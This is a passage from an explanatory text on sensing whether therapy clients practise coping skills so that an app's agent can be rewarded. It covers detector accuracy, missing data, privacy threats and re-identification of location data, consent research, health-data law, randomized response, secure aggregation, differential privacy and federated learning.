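The gain comes mainly from arithmetic. When the detector from the earlier worked example (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90) looked for the walk all week, only about 14 percent of its detections were real. Suppose it looks only at the planned time, and the woman keeps 60 percent of her plans. The share of correct detections becomes

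(0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 92 percent.

That figure is somewhat optimistic, because false alarms are more likely in that window than at a random hour. When Jo cancels, the woman may go to the park alone. With a specificity of 0.70, the figure falls to 80 percent, which is still far better than 14 percent.

She and her therapist agree on a plan anyway, so the app can reuse it, though somebody has to enter it. She has to name the places she often visits only once. In the study by Meyerhoff and colleagues, participants looked at maps on some evenings and labeled each place where they had spent more than ten minutes as home, work, shopping and so on. The software then applied those labels in the weeks when participants were not asked for them.

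A strict check will miss good practice. Jo may suggest three o'clock or a different park, or they may go to a museum because of rain, which the written definition would accept as a reasonable substitute. A button for moving the plan would catch some of these cases. When the check fails, the app should record that it did not confirm the walk, since the phone's absence from the park doesn't show that she stayed at home.

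A successful check also doesn't show that Jo came. Xu and colleagues used the number of nearby Bluetooth devices as a rough sign of company, but in a park on a Saturday, many of those devices may belong to strangers. Recognizing Jo's phone would solve that problem, but it would mean tracking a person who never signed up. A short question on a sample of Saturdays is simpler and intrudes less on Jo.

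### Breathing and relaxation

Other skills have their own physical signs, some quite specific. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so at six breaths a minute, a common pace for slow breathing, heart rate rises and falls once every ten seconds. A watch that measures the time between heartbeats could look for a strong ten-second rhythm while the arm is still.

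If the written rule requires one minute of breathing, the detector has only six breaths to analyze. A five-minute session has 30 and should be much easier to recognize. False alarms are likely because heart rate naturally rises and falls at close to that pace, a rhythm linked to the control of blood pressure, and because slow singing or prayer can produce the same pattern. Movement disturbs the optical sensors in most watches, so the detector would tend to miss practice on a bumpy bus.

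Heart rate variability over a whole day is a poor measure of coping-skill practice. It differed between the groups in the study by Lampe and colleagues, and sleep, illness, exercise and alcohol all affect it. The detector should compare a few minutes of data with the minutes just before them. To test it, the designer could start with audio-guided sessions, because the app knows when those begin and end. People then also need to practice without the guide, in ordinary places, and press a button when they finish, because a detector that works only for someone sitting quietly with headphones on would add nothing to the audio log.

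Muscle relaxation is harder to detect. A wrist-worn device records the same stillness and falling heart rate whether the person is relaxing each muscle in turn, watching television or dozing off.

### Sleep schedules

In CBT for insomnia, people often agree to get up at the same time every day, however badly they slept. This is unusually easy to detect with sensors because getting up involves moving at an agreed time. If that time is 7:00, a rule might count the practice as done when the person takes their first 50 steps between 6:30 and 7:30 and doesn't then stay still for a long period. Unlocking the phone is weaker evidence, since many people do that in bed.

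The reward should depend on getting up rather than on hours slept, which people can't control and devices measure less well. Wearables infer sleep largely from stillness and heart rate, so they can mistake lying awake for sleep, and people with insomnia often lie awake. The detector should be checked separately on weekends, when a fixed schedule is hardest to keep. Students in the GLOBEM data spent the most time in bed around weekends.

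### Exposure

Some exposure exercises take place at a specific location. If a man who fears crowded shops plans to spend 20 minutes in a supermarket, his phone can confirm that he arrived and how long he stayed. A phone that records its location every five minutes would take about four location readings in that time, but it might miss a three-minute visit entirely. He could also have spent the time in the parking lot, or gone in with headphones on and his eyes on the floor, which would defeat much of the purpose. A faster heartbeat might suggest fear, but climbing stairs could also cause it.

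Many exposures have no fixed place. The person afraid of dogs may meet a calm one anywhere, and someone with social anxiety may practice by making phone calls. Call logs can record these calls, but a designer can't assume that every call is progress. Among people with depression and social anxiety in the study by Meyerhoff and colleagues, an increase in calls preceded an increase in social anxiety (a correlation of .25). The study doesn't show why. It also found no link between any of its sensor features and later general anxiety, so a designer can't rely on general movement to show how exposure is going either. As with the walk, it is better to check a specific plan and ask what happened.

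### Thoughts leave only words

When the woman on the bus weighs the thought about Jo's pity, nothing about her position or heartbeat identifies what she is doing. The only possible trace is in anything she later writes or says about it.

*Behavioral Activation and Depression Symptomatology* (2021) looked for signs of activation in the messages of people having therapy by text. Because these messages already exist, the method takes no extra time from patients, though some may find automated reading intrusive. The paper counts discussing, planning or even avoiding activities as possible signs that a patient is engaging with the treatment's ideas. That may be reasonable for following a course of therapy, but a system that rewards practice has to distinguish "I might call her" from "I called her". The paper also had no qualitative review to check the accuracy of its ratings.

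Even researchers with full access to app data have asked people directly about private skills. *Testing How Mindfulness Skills Change for Novice Meditators Using Headspace* (Peña, Zawadzki and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 university employees, some of whom used the meditation app for eight weeks. To find out how well people paid attention and accepted their feelings in daily life, the researchers sent them five surveys a day during four separate four-day periods.

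### Missing data

Suppose the woman's phone battery dies during her two hours in the park. The software now has 22 hours of data, 20 of them at home, so it calculates that she spent 91 percent of her time at home. If she had skipped the walk and stayed home, the figure would have been 92 percent. The features for a day with a dead battery and a day without a walk are nearly the same.

Leaving the phone behind is worse, because the data then look complete. A phone left at home all Saturday records 24 hours at home and no steps. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for such days by checking for other signs of phone use. It flagged about half of all days with step data as days when people were not using or carrying their phones. After excluding people with very little usable data, the researchers filled in the flagged days with estimates based on the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues,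 who studied three unusually reliable patients, treated the days with the least phone activity as missing and did not fill them in.

Filling gaps in the data can be sensible for studying nine-week trends, but it is a mistake when the data determine a reward. If the software replaces a missing Saturday with a typical one, the agent learns from a walk, or the lack of one, that nobody observed. The detector should return "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "no usable data", and "no usable data" should never count as zero.

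Like missing answers, these gaps are unlikely to be random, since batteries tend to run out on long days away from home. In the GLOBEM data, location features were missing 14.5 percent of the time, for reasons including low batteries, failed transfers and withdrawn permission. Many people also stop wearing wearables within weeks, as Meyerhoff and colleagues point out, so a detector that depends on a watch will have the most data on the people most willing to wear one.

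### Differences between phones

Two people who do the same thing can produce different data because they own different phones. In the study by Wang and colleagues, only Android phones supplied data on individual app use, so nearly two-thirds of the test sample had no such data. Meyerhoff and colleagues recruited only Android users. Ji and colleagues kept only iPhone users in one of their two datasets so that everyone would have the same features. A detector developed on one operating system needs to be tested separately on the other.

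How often a phone records its location affects the measured distance as much as the phone's brand does. If the woman and Jo walk a four-kilometer loop in 50 minutes, a location fix every minute will trace most of it. A fix every five minutes will cut the corners and give a shorter distance. With one fix an hour, the fixes before and after the walk might both be at the park gate, giving a distance of zero. Phones often record location less frequently to save power, so the interval between fixes can change from one week to the next on the same phone.

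Step counts also depend on where people carry the phone. A phone in a trouser pocket moves with every step, while one in a handbag, a stroller or a coat left on a bench may miss many of them. Comparing people with their own past removes some of these differences, but only while they keep the same phone and carry it the same way. The app should store the phone model, system version and sampling rate with each day's features, and start a new personal baseline when any of them changes. Otherwise, an agent may attribute 1,000 extra steps to its latest message when an upgrade caused them.

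## What the data reveal and how to keep them on the phone

To check whether the woman met Jo at the park gate, her phone needs about two and a half hours of location data. If an app recorded her location all week and sent it to a server, the data would also show where she sleeps and works, and which building she visits for therapy. The harm this could do depends on who sees the data.

### Who might see the data

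A threat model lists possible observers and what each of them could do. A therapy app developer's staff can usually read whatever reaches its servers, as can anyone who breaks into them. A cloud company may store the data or run the language model that scores written answers. Advertising and analytics companies can receive data through code that developers build into their apps. Employers and insurers rarely have direct access, but they might sponsor the app or buy data. The woman's partner may know her passcode. In a custody dispute, a court could order the company to hand over its records or the woman to hand over her phone.

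Users worry most that people they know will see their data. In studies covered by the 2024 review *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, students worried about university staff they knew, and employees worried about their bosses.

Each kind of record exposes something different:

| Record | What it shows about the walk | What else it could reveal | A possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
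| Yes/no answer | She reports that she went | That she has tasks from a therapist | An insurer learns that she is in treatment |
| Free text | She went, though she nearly canceled | Jo's name and a fear of rejection | Her partner reads what she wrote |
| Location trace | She was in the park | Her home, workplace, clinic and nights elsewhere | A violent ex-partner finds her address |
| Audio | She was near someone talking | What she, Jo and passers-by said | A court hears a private conversation |
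| Wearable record | She moved for 50 minutes | Poor sleep, illness, perhaps heavy drinking | An employer sees that she sleeps four hours a night |

Keeping data on the phone protects the user from the developer, the cloud company and anyone who breaks into their servers. A court can't obtain records from a company that never had them. But a partner who can unlock the phone can still see the data, and anyone nearby can read a notification such as "Time for your panic exercise". The app needs its own passcode and neutral notifications, and it needs to delete records after a short time.

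Audio is the hardest to justify. In *The Relationship Between Smartphone-Recorded Environmental Audio and Symptomatology of Anxiety and Depression*, Di Matteo, Fotinos and colleagues (2020) wanted to know only how loud each recording was and whether it contained speech. Their app recorded 15 seconds every five minutes and sent the recordings to a server, where a Google service turned any speech into text. The team then deleted the audio but kept the words, as pairs in random order. The phone could have measured the volume and sent one number. In the woman's case, recording would also capture Jo, who never agreed to it, and wouldn't show that the walk was the planned one.

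### Why removing names does not protect location data

Deleting the woman's name from a location trace would not make it anonymous, because hardly anyone else goes to the same places at the same times. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of data that located 1.5 million people hourly, to the nearest phone antenna. Four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Making the data coarser lowered that share only slowly, so the researchers concluded that even coarse data provide little anonymity.

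To identify the owner of a location trace, and not just single the trace out, an attacker has to know a few places where a particular person has been. A colleague, an ex-partner or anyone who follows her posts can easily know this. The attacker finds the one trace that includes all of those places and can then read the rest of it, including her visits to the clinic.

Location data can reveal where and when people moved even if the map and the calendar are hidden as well. One public dataset of 100,000 people in Japan gives only positions on an unlabeled grid and day numbers from 0 to 74. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered the real places and dates. They compared crowding across the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying rotations and mirror images, and found a near-perfect match with Nagoya. Five weekdays with weekend-like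 movement matched the public holidays of autumn 2019, and one very quiet Saturday matched a typhoon.

In these data, one known place and time singled out about 13 percent of people, and two singled out 97 percent. If an attacker knew the times less exactly, two still singled out at least three-quarters of people. Home and workplace together were unique for 68 percent of people, and adding one more regular place raised that to 91 percent. The researchers chose not to try to name anyone.

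They also tested defenses. The traces still matched Nagoya after they added random errors on a scale of about one kilometer to every position. Random errors also protect home addresses poorly, because people return home repeatedly and the errors average out. With each of the three methods they tried, settings strong enough to protect people distorted the data badly, and milder settings left most of the identifying pattern in place. *There goes Wally* (2018) reports that people who traveled far or covered a large area were 100 times more likely to be identified. An app that collected traces would therefore pose the greatest risk to the users who go out most, which is what behavioral activation asks people to do.

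Scrambling identifiers has similar limits. In *Using Mobile Phone Sensor Technology for Mental Health Research*, Boonstra, Nicholas and colleagues (2018) used an app to record which other phones were nearby. To protect the owners of those phones, the app replaced each Bluetooth address with a scrambled code, called a hash, before the data left the handset. Unless the scrambling uses a secret key, an attacker can recover an address by hashing every possible one and looking for matches, although the paper describes hashes as impossible to reverse. Each phone also keeps the same code, so Jo's would appear in the data every Saturday as the same unnamed phone.

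### The result can be sensitive too

A label can reveal a person's condition without location data. An employer who saw "Practiced panic exposure, 20 minutes" would learn that the person probably has panic disorder. Even "walk: yes" is revealing if it comes from an app for depression. The phone could send "task 2: yes" and store what "task 2" means only on the device, which would help if someone stole the data it sent. It wouldn't help much with an app that treats only one condition, because having an account is already revealing.

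Timing can also reveal the result. If the phone contacts the server only after a confirmed walk, anyone who can see the connection knows she took one, even if the message is encrypted. The phone can avoid this by sending a message of the same size every Sunday night, whether or not she walked.

### Checking the walk on the phone

Suppose that only the woman's phone stores the plan and runs the check described earlier.

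From 10:30 to 1:00 on Saturday, the phone counts steps and records its location every five minutes. It records nothing during the rest of the week, so if Jo moves the walk to three o'clock and nobody updates the plan, the app will have no data on it. Recording uses little battery power. In Boonstra and colleagues' study, scanning for location and nearby phones every five minutes shortened average battery life from 21.3 to 18.8 hours. At that rate, two and a half hours of scanning would use less than 2 percent of a full charge. Missing data are a bigger problem, because phones in that study completed only about half their scheduled scans. Of 30 planned location readings on Saturday, the app might get 15.

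The phone then reduces the readings to a few features: its shortest distance from the gate, the minutes of walking and the number of readings it obtained. It should also record whether anyone moved or used it, since Kim and colleagues needed this information to find days when people had left their phones behind. Replacing the readings with these features erases the route, but it also prevents anyone from recalculating old walks if the developer later discovers that the software undercounts steps when someone pushes a stroller.

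Next, the phone compares the features with the plan and stores only the resulting label. The label doesn't show near misses. If the plan requires at least 15 minutes of walking, a 14-minute walk is labeled "not confirmed", the same as a day in bed. Adding a short reason, such as "right place, too little walking", would keep some of that information and reveal little more.

Before the phone deletes the readings, the app can show her the label and let her correct it. No one can check the label against the readings once they are gone, so it may be worth keeping them until that night. However, someone holding her phone might find them during those several hours, and she would have one more question to answer. Seeing how the app labeled her Saturday may also cause some reactivity, meaning that she changes her behavior because it is being monitored.

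Deletion has to include copies of the data in backups and crash reports. Once every copy is gone, nobody can investigate a complaint. If a therapist sees three walks marked "not confirmed" and the patient insists that she went every time, neither of them can find out whether the phone failed. The developer also loses the examples it would need to retrain the detector.

Finally, the designer has to decide what the phone sends. If the agent runs on the phone, the phone can send nothing, but then the developer may not notice that a system update has broken the detector for thousands of people. One label a week from each user would show a sudden drop, but it would also put a health record on a server. Either way, the phone should store the detector's version number with each label so that it can discard results from a faulty version.

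Volunteers can make up for part of this loss. A few hundred users could share their raw data for a month so the developer can measure errors and improve the detector. But the volunteers may differ from other users. In *Feasibility and acceptability of collecting passive phone usage and sensor data*, Funk, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,164 medical interns with iPhones to share sensor data. Sixty-seven percent of White interns agreed, compared with 54 percent of Asian interns and 52 percent of those from other groups underrepresented in medicine. A detector tuned on volunteers may work less well for the people who declined, and the developer would have no data from them to detect the problem.

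### Language models on the phone

Any smartphone can apply the few rules that check the walk. Checking written answers takes a language model, and small ones now run on phones. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) compared nine models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, on health-monitoring tasks, then ran the best of them on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, a high-end phone from 2023 with 8 gigabytes of memory. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*, Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues (2026) found that models with fewer than 2 billion parameters answered quickly and made predictable demands on the device. *MindGap* (2026), a proposal for a trauma program that runs on the phone, puts the practical range at 2 to 7 billion parameters, with response times under a second on the most expensive phones.

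There is less evidence on whether such models would score practice accurately. Soyebo and colleagues predicted stress, and *Menta* (2025) deals with signs of mental illness in social media posts. Neither task is much like deciding whether "Nearly cancelled on Jo" describes a walk that happened. In the stress study, sensor features predicted stress only marginally better, on average, than people's own reports, so collecting more intrusive data may gain little. The designer should give the small model the same human-coded answers as a large cloud model and compare their errors for each skill.

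Memory is the main limit on older phones. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.5 gigabytes compressed to 4 bits. Even the compressed version could be too much for a phone with 4 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold the operating system and other apps. A 1-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs only half a gigabyte. Compression can reduce accuracy, so developers should test the compressed version. If a phone can't run any suitable model, the app should fall back on tapped answers. Quietly sending the text to a server instead would give people with cheaper phones less privacy.

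*HealthSLM-Bench* measured speed, memory use and processor load, which don't translate directly into hours of battery life. Battery use hardly matters for one short answer a day, because the phone can score it overnight while charging. An agent that holds long conversations on the phone would use far more power. If those conversations run on a cloud model instead, scoring answers on the phone protects privacy much less, because the woman may tell the agent about Jo.

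### Learning on one phone

An agent can also learn without sending data off the phone. A simple bandit algorithm only has to store how often it tried each option and how often practice followed, and those few numbers fit on any phone. But one person supplies very little data to learn from.

Suppose that the Friday suggestion raises the woman's chance of a walk from 25 to 40 percent, and the phone records every walk correctly. A year would include 26 Fridays with the suggestion and 26 without. There is still about a 15 percent chance that the weeks without the suggestion will have at least as many walks as the weeks with it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the phone would need about 150 weeks of each option, or almost six years, but her therapy will probably be over in four months.

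The agent can act before it has statistical proof, since choosing the slightly worse message for a while means only a few missed walks. Learning on the phone works best for decisions that come up every day and options whose effects differ a lot. If one message raised her breathing practice from 20 to 60 percent of days, the phone could detect that in about 40 days. The developer can also supply starting estimates from an earlier trial with volunteers, which each phone then adjusts to its owner. Learning jointly from many phones, as in federated learning, is faster but requires each phone to send some information.

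### What people agree to share

People's willingness depends on both the data and the recipient. Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals' Perspectives on Sharing*, asked 211 US adults, most of them with symptoms of depression or anxiety, about an app that would pass on their data. These are the shares who were comfortable:

| Data | Doctor | Electronic health record | Family |
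|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| Mood | 82% | 72% | 51% |
| Physical activity | 77% | 72% | 52% |
| Social activity | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| Call and text logs | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Location | 58% | 50% | 46% |

Willingness did not clearly differ by age, depression or anxiety. The figures probably overstate the general public's willingness, because all the participants had already joined a study that tracked their phones and because "It wouldn't matter to me" was counted as comfortable.

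Other groups were more doubtful. In *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, Zhang, Eisner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 309 people in the UK. Forty-three percent were comfortable with researchers using passive sensing, 24 percent were not, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Only 4 of 20 kinds of data had majority support: heart rate, sleep, mood and fears of getting worse. In focus groups described in *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression*, people who had recovered from depression named location among the most sensitive data. They also considered passive sensing a greater burden on their privacy than questions about mood, even though passive sensing takes no effort.

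People's actual sharing of data is less consistent than their stated willingness to share it. In *Acceptability of Personal Sensing Among People With Alcohol Use Disorder*, all 169 people who enrolled agreed to share their location, call logs and the content of their texts. By contrast, *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* describes an online study in which 14 of 70 people shared their location and 31 shared text messages. The people with alcohol use disorder had come in person to a research team and knew what the study involved, which may explain much of the difference.

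In Guo, Frederick and colleagues' *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone and Wearable Assessment Protocol for Adolescents* (2026), 33 of 38 teenagers allowed the app to collect selfies, but only 5 of 28 allowed it to record what they typed. Funk and colleagues' interns were asked about five types of data and agreed least often to share their location. Location was also last on the list, so some interns may have declined only because they were tired of agreeing to requests.

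Roque and Felt (2025) surveyed 1,489 adults in the United States for *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, and only 30 percent were interested in being able to share data with an insurer. In Germany, about 57 percent would share health data with health insurers for medical research, while 66 percent would refuse to share it with technology companies, according to *Health data sharing in Germany*. The two surveys asked different questions, but a designer shouldn't assume that attitudes in one country hold in another.

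People tend to withdraw early. In Di Matteo and colleagues' audio study, 86 of 205 people withdrew, 75 of them before logging in, perhaps because of the permissions the app requested or the awkward setup. Most people who start stay. Only 2 of the 71 teenagers who enrolled in Guo and colleagues' study withdrew, though several families had declined to join because of privacy concerns. Ninety-four percent of the interns who agreed to share data were still sharing it after two months.

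People who keep sharing data do not always still consent to it. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* covers 614 people in a depression study. Of those who stopped answering surveys after eight weeks, 45 percent went on sharing Fitbit data, for an average of 42 weeks. Some may have been happy to share it, and others may have forgotten they were doing so. A participant in Boonstra and colleagues' study did forget, and was uneasy about how easily that had happened. A therapy app should stop sensing when a person stops using it, and should ask for consent again every month or two even if they keep using it.

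People also want to be able to withdraw data they have shared. Seventy percent of Roque and Felt's respondents wanted to be able to delete everything they had contributed, 65 percent one type of data, and 44 percent a particular moment. A patient quoted in *Smartphone-Based Self-Monitoring in First Episode Psychosis* wanted staff to ask each time before looking, because consent can change. On-device storage makes all of this much easier, since the woman can delete Saturday's data without writing to anyone.

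### Consent and health-data law

In the United States, the rules depend on who provides the app. Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy* that HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers health plans, claims clearinghouses and providers that bill electronically. It also covers companies that handle data for them. HIPAA probably applies if the woman's clinic supplies the app, but usually not if she downloads it herself. In November 2026, Hughes reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that a new rule should also get patients their records faster. But once the woman sends her records to an app she chose, HIPAA generally no longer protects them there.

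The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates consumer apps instead. Its Health Breach Notification Rule, updated in July 2024, requires many of them to tell users when someone obtains their health data without their authorization. The FTC has accused BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral of sharing health information with advertising platforms and has issued orders against all three. Congress could add to these rules, but according to Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a Senate committee amended one bill in August 2026 to remove a requirement to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data.

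Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most businesses since March 2024, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data and again before sharing them, as Mondaq's *Washington My Health My Data Act & Other Privacy Frameworks* explains. It also covers health information that a company infers, so a label such as "practiced panic exposure" would count even if the user never typed anything. Users can sue under the act, and in the first case, in February 2025, a consumer accused Amazon of collecting precise locations through advertising code in other companies' apps, according to National Law Review's *CONGRATULATIONS, YOU'RE A HEALTH COMPANY NOW*.

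The Washington law also bans geofences within 2,000 feet of a health facility if a company uses them to track people. A geofence is a virtual boundary that triggers an action when a phone crosses it. If a man with a fear of hospitals plans to sit in a waiting room for 20 minutes, an app that uses a geofence to check that he arrived might break the law. The developer would need legal advice or should have the app ask him whether he went.

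Nevada and Connecticut have similar laws but leave enforcement to their attorneys general. Utah restricts what mental health chatbots can do with users' data. From January 1, 2027, California will treat businesses that offer health care chatbots as health care providers under its medical confidentiality law, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. The definition covers generative AI marketed as supporting health services, which would include many therapy agents. New York's governor vetoed a strict health privacy bill in 2025, but the legislature was considering it again in May 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *IAB Health Privacy Insights* (2026).

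In the European Union, protection depends on the kind of data rather than on the provider. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, and a consumer app usually needs explicit consent to use them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so "walk: yes" from a depression app very probably qualifies. Users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and they can demand a copy of their data or have them deleted. A company that processes health data on a large scale must also assess the risks beforehand.

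Even if an app keeps all its data on the phone, the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent to store or read information on the device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. The European Commission proposed changes to the directive and the GDPR in November 2025, so developers should check which version of each applies at launch. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation meant to make sharing easier, will let people add data from wellness apps to their health records if they consent. It came into force in March 2025 but mostly applies from 2029. Germany has also passed two acts to increase sharing for care and research (Fesl, Lang and colleagues, 2026, *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*).

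Whatever the law requires, people can't consent to something they misunderstand. In a UK survey reported in *Willingness to Share Internet Use Data for Research on Early Disease Detection*, more than 40 percent of respondents wrongly believed that sharing "internet use data" would include the content of their emails. The woman's app could ask about the walk on a separate screen from its requests for other data: "On Saturday from 10:30 to 1:00, this phone will check whether you are at the park. Your location stays on the phone, and we delete it that night. If you say no, everything else in the app works the same."

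## Learning from many users without collecting individual records

The agent on the woman's phone needs data on whether she went for her walk, because that determines its reward. A developer can learn whether Friday suggestions work in general without knowing about her walk. In the earlier example, the total numbers of walks with and without the suggestion were enough to favor it, and those totals don't show which weeks were hers.

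The developer can therefore separate two kinds of learning. On-device detection produces each user's record, which stays on that user's phone and sets the reward for that user's agent. Totals from many phones shape the shared policy, the rule for choosing messages that every new user's agent starts with. Several techniques can produce such totals or train a shared model, and they differ in what the server receives and whom users have to trust.

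### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 for surveys about sensitive behavior. In one version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands tails and answers truthfully if it lands heads. The interviewer can't tell whether any particular "yes" was forced, but can estimate how many people would truthfully answer "yes" because the coin forces about half the answers.

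A phone can do something similar with a random number. Suppose that with probability 0.731 it reports truthfully whether the woman practiced, and otherwise it reports the opposite. A "yes" is then 0.731/0.269 = 2.72 times as likely if she practiced as if she didn't. The natural logarithm of that ratio is epsilon, which here equals 1. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy. At an epsilon of 0 the report is no better than a coin toss, and at 3 it is truthful 95 percent of the time. At 1, an employee who thought there was a 50 percent chance that she had practiced would raise that estimate to only 73 percent after seeing her "yes".

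The developer can correct the total because the error rate is known. If a share *y* of reports say "yes", the estimated practice rate is

(*y* − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269).

Suppose 450 of 1,000 people practice on a given day. About 329 of them report "yes", as do about 148 of the other 550, for a total of 477. The formula converts this 47.7 percent back to 45 percent. The added noise raises the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) from 1.6 to about 3.4 percentage points, so the developer would need almost five times as many people for the same precision. The formula also doesn't correct the detector's own mistakes.

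The server receives one unreliable report per person, so users only have to trust the software on their phones, not the server. But the technique is suited only to totals across users. An agent rewarded based on these reports would get the wrong answer about its own user 27 percent of the time, so the woman's agent should use the true label on her phone.

### Repeated reports reveal more

If her phone sends such a report every day for 30 days, the epsilons add up to 30. This rule, called basic composition, gives an upper limit on what the reports reveal together. At 30 the limit is meaningless, since it allows one history of practice to make the reports about 10 trillion times as likely as another. The number of "yes" reports could also reveal how often she practices, because someone who practices every day would send about 22 in the month, compared with about 8 for someone who never practices.

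The developer could divide an epsilon of 1 across the 30 days, but each report would be truthful only 50.8 percent of the time. With 1,000 people, the standard error for one day's practice rate would be 95 percentage points. It is much better for each phone to pick one day of the month at random and report only on that day. The total epsilon is still 1, and the monthly average has the same standard error as before, 3.4 percentage points. However, the developer loses the daily figures, and the next month adds another 1 to the total epsilon.

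### Secure aggregation

Randomized response adds noise to every report, while secure aggregation hides each report but gives the server the exact sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed secure aggregation for training models across phones.

Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means a walk. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone in the pair adds it to its value, and the other subtracts it from its own. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 120 becomes 20.

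| | Walk | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Sent to server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 1 | | +37 | +82 | 20 |
| Phone B | 0 | −37 | | +54 | 17 |
| Phone C | 1 | −82 | −54 | | 65 |

The numbers sent add up to 102, which wraps around to 2, the correct number of walks. Each number alone looks random. If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its secret numbers don't cancel, so in practical systems the other phones send the server what it needs to remove them.

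Users have to trust that the server follows the rules. *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* (2019) notes that practical systems typically assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can from the results. A dishonest server could invent 99 phones that all report zero and add the woman's as the hundredth, so that the sum would be her answer. Even an honest server can learn her answer by comparing totals. If 412 people walked in a group that included her and 411 walked in the same group without her, then she walked. A faulty phone could also report 50 walks, and the server couldn't identify it without a separate check.

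### Differential privacy and noise on the total

Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + δ.

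Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the first part of the limit fails, and is zero in the simplest version. Randomized response meets this definition, but adding noise once to the total is far more accurate. One person can change a count of walkers by at most 1, so for an epsilon of 1, random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people is enough, however many people the count includes.

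If a server adds the noise, it sees every record first, so users must trust the company and its security. Alternatively, each phone can add a small share of the noise before secure aggregation, so the server sees only the noisy sum.

The definition also depends on what counts as one person's data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends protecting everything a user contributes, which is natural when each user has one device. Some studies protect only a single reading, which gives much weaker protection to someone who contributes thousands. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) explains that the epsilon for a group grows with its size, so the limit for one person doesn't fully cover a group. If Jo also used the app and both phones reported the same walk, the limit for the two together would be 2.

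Differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about a user that would be the same without her data. If the totals show that people in her clinic's program rarely practice on Mondays, anyone who knows she is in the program can guess that she rarely does either.

### Who disappears in the noise

Noise does the most damage to small numbers. This table gives standard errors in percentage points for one report per person at an epsilon of 1:

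| | No privacy noise | Noise on the total | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 45% practice | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 people, 2% practice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 50 people, 45% practice | 7.0 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| 50 people, 2% practice | 2.0 | 3.5 | 13.7 |

Randomized response cannot distinguish a skill that 2 percent of 1,000 people practice from one that nobody practices. Exposure exercises could easily be that rare on a given day, so training an agent on totals collected this way would not reveal any benefit from encouraging the exercises.

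Small groups have the same problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users read the app in Spanish, and because of a clumsy translation, the Friday suggestion reduces their walks by 10 per 100 weeks while adding 15 for everyone else. The average is still a gain of almost 14, so the shared policy sends the suggestion to everybody. To find the harm, the developer would have to compare 25 Spanish-reading users who got the suggestion with 25 who didn't. The standard error of that comparison would be about 11 walks per 100 weeks without privacy noise and 29 with randomized response.

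Noise can also reduce a trained model's performance more for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) found that, in models trained on health records to detect high blood pressure, strong noise reduced performance more for people without the condition than for people with it. This result comes from one dataset, and a different group could lose most in another. A developer should measure errors for each group before choosing an epsilon, perhaps with volunteers' data. Reporting separate totals for groups that don't overlap uses no extra epsilon, because each person is in only one group, but reporting totals for the same people by age and again by diagnosis does.

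### Federated learning

A detector that recognizes slow breathing from a watch has to learn from many examples, and collecting them would mean collecting heart data from many people. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, trains the model on their devices instead. In the process that *Learning From Others Without Sacrificing Privacy* (Liu, Goetz and colleagues, 2021) describes, a server sends the current model to a randomly chosen set of devices, and each device trains it briefly on its own data. The devices send back the changed model parameters, which the server averages into a new model before starting again with another set. Many systems give more weight in the average to devices with more data.

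This serves both kinds of learning. The model is shared, but once it is on the woman's phone, it can label her breathing for her agent, and the label can stay on the phone. However, *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) points out that developers usually put the finished model on a server, so people still have to send it their data each time they use it.

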